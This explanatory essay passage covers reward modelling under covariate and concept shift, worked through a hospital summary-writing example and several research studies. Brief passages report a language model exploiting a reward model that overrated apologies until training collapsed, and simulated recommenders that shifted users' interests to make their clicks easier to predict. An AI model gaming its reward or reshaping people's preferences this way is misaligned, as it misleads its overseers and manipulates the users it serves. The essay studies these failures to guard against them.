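Logistic regression on the new person's comparisons recovers the weights. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the error in the directions that the comparisons cover. The bound is proportional to √(k/n) for k weights and n comparisons. For a doctor with p = 0.9, 100 comparisons would give an estimate of θ = 2.2 with a standard error of about 0.33. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that reward models built on embeddings also converge to the true reward, up to an additive constant.

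### What response times add

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long people take to choose. They use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one response builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. People with strong preferences therefore decide faster. With thresholds at ±1/2, the average choice z and the average time t satisfy

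θ·d = ½ × (average z) / (average t).

A doctor with p = 0.9 has an average z of 0.8 and an average t of 0.18, which gives 2.2. A doctor with no preference has an average t of 0.25. Because this ratio is proportional to θ·d, a fixed matrix can now recover the weights. The method needs more than one new judge because it averages over several people with the same weights answering the same question.

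In a simulation, Sun and colleagues tested the linear model and GPT-2, a small language model, on people whose weights came from a different distribution from those in training:

| Model | Familiar people, choices only | New people, choices only | Familiar people, with times | New people, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 93.6% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |

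Using response times greatly improved accuracy on new people but reduced it on familiar ones. The simulated times came from the same drift-diffusion process that the method assumes, which favours the method. On real food choices by 42 participants, with 16 examples in the prompt, using response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on new people from 63.1% to 70.5%.

These results show that response times can help a transformer adapt, but they don't include the most relevant comparison, logistic regression fitted to each new person's choices. With only 16 choices, that estimate would be noisy, and response times might add useful information. Response times would also help when someone always chooses the same way, because logistic regression then sets no upper limit on the weight. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably. In the hospital, a doctor's response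 time would also depend on the length of the summary and on interruptions.

### Reversing the examples

A reward model might use the text of the examples without learning which response the judge preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt and leaving the responses unchanged. They used reward models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, four example pairs per prompt, and three datasets of simulated users. In two of the datasets, each user cared about a single quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. They kept only swaps after which every user consistent with the examples would prefer the other response in the test pair, and they tested pairs the model had judged correctly before the swap. A model that had learned the judge's preferences from the examples should therefore have changed its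 answer every time.

On average, the models changed their answers in 14.05% of cases. Telling them to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. For the smaller model, it raised the rate from 6.83% to 8.98% on one dataset and lowered it from 20.82% to 8.17% on another.

The models made some use of the examples. On one dataset, including examples raised the smaller model's accuracy on its training data from 48.44% to 97.06%. Its accuracy on new pairs was only 53.33%, so it had probably memorised associations between the examples and the answers. Across all the datasets and both models, accuracy on new pairs was between 51% and 60%. Many of the originally correct answers must therefore have been lucky guesses, and a model that has inferred nothing about a user has no basis for changing its guess. The study shows that these small models failed to learn from four examples, but not how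 much better larger models would do.

Wang and colleagues got better results by having the examples change some of the model's parameters. For each example, their method takes the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected responses, k⁺ and k⁻, and adds

η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

to a weight matrix, where η is a step size and v is a direction associated with higher reward. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of this update. With this method the models changed their answers in 77.81% of cases, and accuracy on new pairs rose to between 61% and 75%. The rate can stay below 100% because the reversed update may be too small to overcome the model's default preference.

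The hospital could run this test before trusting a reward model that adapts in context. Without collecting new verdicts, it could put several comparisons from the children's doctors in the prompt, swap the labels, and see whether the scores change.

### A stated reward as evidence

If the hospital only suspects that the standard has changed, it can keep every reward that is consistent with what it knows. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes one way to do this. Designers write a reward with particular conditions in mind, so the method treats that reward as evidence about what the designer wants in those conditions and leaves open what the designer wants elsewhere.

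Their example is a robot that should reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it. To infer what the designer really wants, the method assumes that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment if it followed the stated reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Since the training environment contains no lava, changing the penalty for lava doesn't change V, and the stated reward provides no evidence about it. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit, the method takes as known both the rewards the designer could have chosen and how the robot turns a reward into behaviour.

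The robot then samples possible rewards and picks the route whose worst-case reward is highest. In simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot mostly avoided the lava, while one that took the stated reward literally often drove through it. In one version of the experiment, which closely resembles a reward model, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, each described by 50 numbers, none of which specifically detected lava. Inverse reward design still worked well there, but it did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three known terrains. The classifier's output was a non-linear transformation of the 50 numbers, which made it harder to infer both a suitable reward and how uncertain that reward was.

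In the hospital example, the method's usefulness depends on whether the input includes the ward. If it doesn't, brief summaries are already familiar, and the adult labels set their reward at 0.9 with little uncertainty. If it does, summaries from the children's ward are unfamiliar inputs, like lava, and both versions of the example remain possible.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to an alternative. If the hospital maximises the lowest possible approval rate, it should make 40% of the summaries brief, as calculated earlier. Suppose it instead maximises the lowest possible improvement over the ward's current summaries, 20% of which are brief. If a share b of the summaries is brief, the improvement is 0.4b − 0.08 in version 1 and 0.12 − 0.6b in version 2. Any change from b = 0.2 makes one of these negative, so the hospital should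 keep the current mix. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by using average behaviour in the training environment as the reference, but they expect the right reference to depend on the situation.

They also point out that a cautious robot avoids both lava and unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be essential. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes this kind of caution as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible true reward functions.

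### Mixing candidate rewards

Concept extrapolation also keeps several candidate rewards, but puts more emphasis on generating them. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong describes it as extending a concept to conditions where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. In one of his examples, every smiling face in a set of photographs has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". Once a system trained on these photographs sees images where the expression and the word don't match, it should produce two candidate rewards, one for smiles and one for the word "happy".

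Unlabelled data is therefore useful even when it can't show what the new labels should be. Armstrong gives the example of images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. Any curve in either digit could explain the labels, so there are hundreds of candidate features. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one show that the useful distinction is whether the labels depend on the top digit or the bottom one.

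The system can then ask a person which candidate is right, or combine them. Armstrong suggests adding their logarithms. Since log R₁ + log R₂ = log(R₁ × R₂), this ranks outputs by the product of their rewards. If the hospital includes the ward in the input, the rewards from both versions fit the adult labels and can serve as candidates:

| Summary | Reward in version 1 | Reward in version 2 | Product |
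|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Detailed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Detailed summaries are the better choice. If version 2 is true, the AI gets 90% approval instead of 30%. If nothing has changed, it gets 50% instead of 90%, so the caution lowers approval by 40 percentage points.

The plain average of the two rewards, the halfway reward from earlier, also favours detailed summaries. The logarithm matters when an output is very bad under one candidate. An output with rewards of 0.9 and 0.05 has a higher average than an output with 0.45 under both, but a much lower product (0.045 against 0.20).

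The choice depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If we add 5 to all the rewards, the products become 29.8 and 29.7, and the rule selects the risky output. Scores from the Bradley–Terry model have no natural zero, so the hospital should apply the rule to approval rates.

Mixing works best when some output does well under every candidate. An AI that could write a brief summary that included the doses might satisfy both groups of doctors. Filan objects that some candidates are opposites. For example, someone who wants a high bank balance today might, once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, still want a high one under one candidate but a low one under another. No compromise would do well under both. Armstrong agrees that mixing fails for strictly opposed values, and calls it "more a placeholder than a full method". But he argues that people's preferences rarely reverse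 without a reason, so a system can give little weight to reversals with no evidence behind them. The hospital can't dismiss version 2 this way, because children's doses give the doctors a good reason to reverse the ranking.

The main objection to inverse reward design and concept extrapolation is that both need the right reward to be among the candidates. Suppose the hospital considers only the adult standard and a slightly stricter one, under which doctors approve brief summaries at a rate of 0.8 and detailed ones at 0.4. Multiplying the approval rates under the two standards gives 0.72 for brief summaries and 0.20 for detailed ones, so the AI writes brief summaries, and in version 2 the children's doctors reject 70% of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of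 the true reward.

Armstrong accepts the point and considers finding the right candidate a bigger challenge than choosing it. But he argues in the AXRP interview that a system with a good model of the world needn't search blindly. A system trained on videos of happy people might infer that its goal is to produce such videos, but "make people happy" is also a fairly simple explanation of the same data, and far simpler than one involving stock prices. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it.

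The reply is plausible for the hospital, since a language model that has learned how doctors calculate children's doses could propose version 2 as a candidate. It is weaker when the new standard depends on something that nobody has written down. In either case, new verdicts can show that the list of candidates is incomplete. If every candidate predicts at least 80% approval for brief summaries, the chance of seven or more rejections in ten is below one in a thousand, so after that result the hospital would go back to collecting labels.

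## Deciding how far to trust an extrapolated reward

Until the children's doctors have given enough verdicts to fit a new reward, the hospital has to decide what to do with the adult reward. It could set the reward aside, use it to choose between finished drafts, or train the AI to maximise it. The more the AI's writing depends on the reward, the more harm an error in the reward does. If only the mix of summaries has changed, the hospital can calculate a limit on that error.

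### A limit that assumes one reward

The value of a policy is the average reward of the outputs it produces. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study how far a reward model's estimate of this value can be from the truth. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They prove that

|estimated value − true value| ≤ C × (training error).

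The training error is the root-mean-square difference between the learned reward and the true reward on the labelled inputs. C is the coverage coefficient, the square root of the mean squared importance weight. It equals 1 if the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the labelled inputs, and it grows as the two distributions diverge.

The proof has three steps. Let e(x) be the learned reward minus the true reward for input x, and let P_U now be the distribution of outputs the policy produces.

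1. The error in the estimated value is the average of e(x) over the policy's outputs, Σ P_U(x) e(x).
2. With w(x) = P_U(x)/P_L(x), this equals Σ P_L(x) w(x) e(x), an average over the labelled inputs.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so the error is at most √(Σ P_L(x) w(x)²) × √(Σ P_L(x) e(x)²).

The first square root is C and the second is the training error. Like importance weighting, Step 2 requires shared support. Tang and colleagues' full theorem adds terms for testing the policy on a limited sample and for clipping the KL penalty, but neither concerns the reward.

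Suppose the hospital's training error is 0.05, which is typical of approval rates fitted to about 136 adult labels. The mean squared weight for the children's ward is 3.25, so C = √3.25 = 1.80, and the hospital's estimate of mean approval there can be wrong by at most 1.80 × 0.05 = 0.09. The error is this large if the reward model overrates brief summaries by 0.007 and detailed ones by 0.11. The error on detailed summaries has little effect on the adult wards, where they are rare, but it affects four-fifths of the children's summaries.

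In practice the hospital would have to estimate the training error too. Tang and colleagues point out that preference labels don't usually reveal it, because it measures how far the learned reward is from the true reward, not from individual verdicts. Approvals have a similar problem. Doctors disagree, so even a perfect reward model would have a mean squared difference of 0.122 from the adult doctors' verdicts. A model with a training error of 0.05 would have a mean squared difference of 0.1245, and it would be hard to tell the two models apart without thousands of labels.

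For language models, Tang and colleagues split the coefficient into two parts:

C ≤ C_prompt × C_policy.

C_prompt measures how much the new prompts differ from the labelled ones. If it is large, the hospital needs labels for different patients. C_policy measures how much the responses to a given prompt have changed. If it is large, the hospital could train the AI less or label its recent summaries.

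The argument uses a single true reward throughout. Tang and colleagues' "reward shift" is a change in the outputs the reward model has to score, so it is a form of covariate shift.

### What a changed reward adds

Now let r_L be the reward that the labels reflect and r_U the reward the designer holds in the new conditions. For each output, the learned reward differs from r_U by

(learned reward − r_L) + (r_L − r_U).

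Averaging over the policy's outputs and applying the earlier proof to the first part gives

|estimated value − true value| ≤ C × (training error) + |average of r_L(x) − r_U(x)|.

The last part is the concept-shift term, which in version 2 is |0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4| = 0.20 for the ward's present mix. This raises the limit on the error from 0.09 to 0.29. The earlier figure of 0.44 for this term ignored the direction of each difference. Direction matters here because the hospital is estimating an average, so overrating brief summaries partly cancels underrating detailed ones.

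With a hundred times as many adult labels, the training error would fall to about 0.005 and the first part of the limit to 0.009. If the adult doctors had instead judged a sample that was 20% brief and 80% detailed, C would be 1 and the first part would be 0.05. The concept-shift term would be 0.20 in both cases, because it depends only on the two rewards and what the AI writes.

The next table compares three policies for the children's ward, each with a training error of 0.05.

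| What the AI writes | C | C × training error | Concept-shift term, version 2 | True approval, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present mix, 20% brief | 1.80 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Only brief | 1.12 | 0.056 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Only detailed | 2.24 | 0.112 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The coverage check gives its best result for the policy that the children's doctors like least, and its worst for the one they like most. Brief summaries do well on the check because the adult wards produced many of them. This mismatch is probably common, since people and AI systems tend to produce what their judges approve of, so the outputs that an old standard favours will also have the most labels.

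These figures depend on leaving the ward out of the input. With the ward included, C is infinite for every policy.

### What optimisation does under each shift

When people's preferences haven't changed, optimisation does harm by finding outputs that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model kept exploiting this until its training collapsed.

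Staying close to the labelled outputs limits this kind of damage. If no output becomes more than four times as common as it was among the labelled ones, C is at most 2. With a training error of 0.05, the estimated value is then wrong by at most 0.1. A KL penalty, like those in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, limits the weights more loosely.

Under concept shift, optimisation can do harm without producing anything unfamiliar. Best-of-N selection is a clear example because it involves no training. The AI writes N drafts, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose each draft for the children's ward has a 20% chance of being brief. The adult reward scores brief summaries higher, so it picks a brief draft whenever there is one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^N.

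| Drafts per patient | Brief summaries picked | C | Approval, version 1 | Approval, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.80 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 59% | 1.13 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 79% | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 97% | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.32 |

With seven drafts, the selected summaries have almost exactly the same mix as the adult wards, so the coverage coefficient is as low as it can be. In version 2, approval has fallen from 0.78 to 0.43 at seven drafts.

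A penalty for moving away from a reference policy therefore protects the hospital only if the reference is acceptable on the children's ward. If the reference is the AI's writing on the adult wards, staying close to it means that 80% of the summaries will be brief, with an approval rate of 0.42 in version 2. If the reference is what the children's ward receives now, staying close to it keeps approval near 0.78. With this second reference, the penalty limits how much the old reward can change the summaries, and it would work equally well without the adult labels.

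### Policies that change what people value

In the hospital example, the doctors' standards stay the same however the AI writes. Some policies also alter the standard by which people judge them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news recommender that causes both kinds of shift at separate rates. It serves ten types of user and chooses among ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The simulation then makes two updates:

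- **Loyalty:** the loyalty of that type of user changes by α₁ × (their interest in the top article).
- **Interest:** their interest in the top article rises by α₂, and the simulation rescales all their interests so that the squares add up to 1.

The first update changes P(x), which is a covariate shift, because more loyal types of user visit more often. The second changes what a given type of user clicks on, P(y|x), which is a concept shift. Krueger and colleagues set α₁ to 0.03 and α₂ to 0.003.

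The slower rate can still reverse a preference. Suppose a recommender always shows sport to a user type with only two interests, 0.8 in politics and 0.6 in sport. Each showing slightly raises the interest in sport, and the rescaling lowers the interest in politics. The two are equal after about 63 showings, and from then on these users prefer sport.

The recommender learned only to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs 20 recommenders in parallel. Every ten steps, copies of the most accurate fifth replace the least accurate fifth. Over 20 trials, the population-based version became accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users and the users' interests faster, and changed those interests more overall. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. Copying the most accurate recommenders favours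 those that predict better, but also those whose users have become easier to predict.

The simulation shows that changing the training method can increase the shift while the performance measure stays the same. The additional shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, and the results also depended on α₁ being larger than α₂. The simulation is crude, and its designers built both shifts into it, so it doesn't show how strongly real recommenders change people's interests.

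Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by moving each recommender between copies of the simulation, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This "context swapping" had worked in two simpler tests but had little effect here. They suggest that the copies diverged until they required different recommendations.

This kind of feedback weakens the evidence from new labels. Suppose the hospital's AI wrote only brief summaries for a year, and the children's doctors got used to looking up doses elsewhere. If their approval of brief summaries rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the concept-shift term for that policy would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Judged by new labels, the old reward would seem to have been nearly right, even if children were receiving more wrong doses than before. The hospital could check by asking children's doctors who have never used the AI's summaries, or by counting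 dosing errors.

However, a changed standard isn't always worse. If the hospital had moved all doses to a separate chart, the doctors would be right to approve brief summaries. Krueger and colleagues want to remove the incentive to change people's preferences without preventing changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

### How large a change would reverse the decision

A hospital that can't yet get verdicts from the children's ward can use sensitivity analysis to work out how much the standard would have to change before its decision became wrong. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift*, propose a version for deciding who should receive a treatment when outcomes are available from one population and only inputs from another. Their main method assumes that the same treatment gives similar people the same expected outcome in both populations.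 To relax that assumption, they let the expected outcome of each action in the second population be a function of its value in the first, such as that value multiplied by a factor. They then vary the factors and see how the estimated reward and the recommended policy change.

For the hospital, the two actions are writing a brief summary and writing a detailed one. If the factors are k_b and k_d, the children's doctors approve brief summaries at a rate of 0.9 × k_b and detailed ones at 0.5 × k_d. Brief summaries remain the better choice as long as

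k_b / k_d > 0.5/0.9 = 0.56.

If only one approval rate has changed, the decision to write briefly is therefore wrong if approval of brief summaries has fallen from 0.9 to below 0.5, or if approval of detailed ones has risen from 0.5 to above 0.9. If both rates may have changed, the earlier limit of 0.2 on the change in each applies.

In version 2, k_b is 0.33 and k_d is 1.8, so the ratio is 0.19, far below the threshold. The adult rates are also uncertain. With 1,000 labels, their 95% confidence intervals extend down to 0.88 for brief summaries and up to 0.57 for detailed ones, so a 0.31 fall in approval of brief summaries might be enough.

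Someone still has to judge whether a change of this size is plausible. A fall of 0.4 would be surprising on another adult ward with similar patients, but not on a ward where brief summaries leave out doses that the next doctor needs. The hospital can also use the threshold to decide what size of change to test for. Detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 takes about seven verdicts, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

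The result depends on which changes the analysis allows. In their simulation, Liu and colleagues applied the same factor to both actions and varied it from 0.1 to 1. A shared factor can't reverse a decision, because 0.9 × k is larger than 0.5 × k for every positive k. A hospital looking for reversals has to vary the two factors separately.

Worst-case planning can miss reversals for a similar reason. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) keeps the distribution of inputs fixed, lets the distribution of outcomes for each input shift by a KL divergence of up to δ, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case average. To allow for version 2, the hospital would need a δ of at least 1.03, the divergence between approval rates of 0.3 and 0.9. At that δ, the worst-case approval rate is 0.3 for brief summaries and 0 for detailed ones, so the method would choose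 brief summaries, which is the wrong decision in version 2. The method considers how bad each choice could be on its own, but brief summaries become the wrong choice when they get worse and detailed ones get better.

### A decision guide

The right response depends on whether the reward has changed and whether the labels cover the outputs in use.

| Situation | Old reward | Optimisation | New labels | Expert |
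|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward, with support | Use it | Allow it while the predicted gain exceeds the possible error | A few, as a check | Reviews a sample |
| Same reward, without support | Use it for familiar outputs only | Keep the AI near the labelled outputs | On the unfamiliar outputs | Judges unfamiliar outputs |
| Changed reward | Stop using it | Stop until there is a new reward | Enough from the new judges to fit one | Decides in the meantime |
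| Unknown | Don't use it to change what the AI does | Keep the present behaviour | A small test straight away | Decides where the plausible rewards disagree |

When the reward stays the same and the training data cover the new policy's outputs, the hospital can compare the policy's predicted gain with the limits on its error. In version 1, an accurate reward model predicts 0.9 for writing only brief summaries and 0.58 for the present mix, a gain of 0.32. With a training error of 0.05, the two estimates could be wrong by up to 0.056 and 0.09, or 0.146 in total. This is less than the predicted gain, so the switch is an improvement even in the worst case. The hospital needs to recalculate C as the AI's writing changes. If C grows, refitting the reward on recent outputs is safer than continuing to optimise the old one.

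**Same reward, without support.** No finite coefficient exists here, so the hospital has no bound on the error. Developers can look for unfamiliar outputs by training several reward models and checking where their scores disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes such ensembles as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation, but calls generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and language models the central obstacle in reward modelling.

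Cautious scoring doesn't remove the need for labels. Zhu and colleagues show that even with unlimited unlabelled data, the limit on how far their policy falls short of the best one is proportional to

√B × (error of the cautious reward on the labelled data),

where B is the largest importance weight that the best policy would give to any state and action. If the best policy writes only brief summaries, B is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If it writes something that never occurs among the labels, B is infinite and the guarantee disappears. An expert then has to judge those outputs.

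**Changed reward.** The hospital should stop using the adult reward on the children's ward, even for tasks that seem harmless. For example, if it sent every summary scoring below 0.6 back for rewriting, then in version 2 it would return all the detailed summaries, which the doctors approve 90% of the time, and let through all the brief ones. If the AI has already trained on the old reward, the hospital should restore the model saved before that training. Doctors can review each summary themselves until they have given enough verdicts to fit a new reward.

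If the hospital doesn't know which version it faces, it can keep the present mix while it collects a few verdicts. Approval under that mix is 0.32 below the best policy's in version 1 and 0.12 below in version 2. Writing only brief summaries matches the best policy in version 1 but falls 0.6 short in version 2. Since the hospital would have to wait only until it had a few verdicts, it has little reason to gamble on brief summaries. If it can't get any verdicts, it can use the sensitivity analysis, or a cautious mixture of candidate rewards, to find the decisions that would be right under every plausible standard. The rest should go to an expert.

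### Which outputs to label first

Fresh labels should go first to the outputs with the highest scores, because optimisation makes those more common. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate this effect for best-of-N selection. If u is an output's rank by score among all possible outputs for a prompt, scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, then the selected output has density N × u^(N−1). With 64 drafts, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores, compared with 4% with four drafts. A reward model could therefore be right about 99% of outputs and still be wrong about nearly half of those selected from 64 drafts.

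Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, reach a similar conclusion for training with a KL penalty. They assume that the true rewards of the original policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model rearranges these scores without changing their distribution. Training then multiplies the probability of an output with score u by a factor proportional to exp(u/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, their formula gives an average true reward of 0.90 for an accurate reward model. The average is still 0.90 if the model reverses the order of the worse half of the outputs, but drops to 0.60 if it reverses the order of the better half.

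Zhang and colleagues also tested this idea with rubrics, which are checklists that a language model uses to score responses. GPT-4.1 refined each rubric by comparing good responses and adding criteria that distinguished them. On health questions, the trained model beat a stronger version of itself 22.4% of the time when the rubrics were refined using one pair of responses from a moderately good model, 26.5% with one pair from a better model, and 34.4% with four varied pairs from several excellent models. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the standard stayed fixed. The experiment supports comparing the best responses carefully, but it didn't test how to allocate a limited number of human labels.

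Gui and colleagues looked more directly for failures among high-scoring outputs. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, they took 32 responses to each prompt and compared how often the four highest-scoring responses were correct with the average. If the top four were correct less often than average on one half of the data, the researchers reduced N and checked the effect on the other half. Such failures were rare, and all occurred in programming tasks. The audit predicted where reducing N would help, but only about as well as the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did. The case for checking high-scoring outputs first therefore rests more on the mathematics of selection than on evidence that the audit outperforms simpler checks.

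The advice reduces the number of labels the hospital needs. A random sample of 50 summaries from the children's ward would contain about ten brief ones, whereas sorting by the adult reward finds ten immediately, which is enough to distinguish version 1 from version 2. If the children's doctors judge these ten, the new labels also directly measure the concept-shift term for brief summaries.

Labelling only the top-scoring outputs would miss those that the old reward underrates. Ten rejected brief summaries would show that the adult reward is wrong, but not that the doctors want detailed ones. The hospital should therefore use some of its labels on a random sample of the other outputs. It also needs to repeat the labelling after each round of training, because a new reward changes which outputs score highest.
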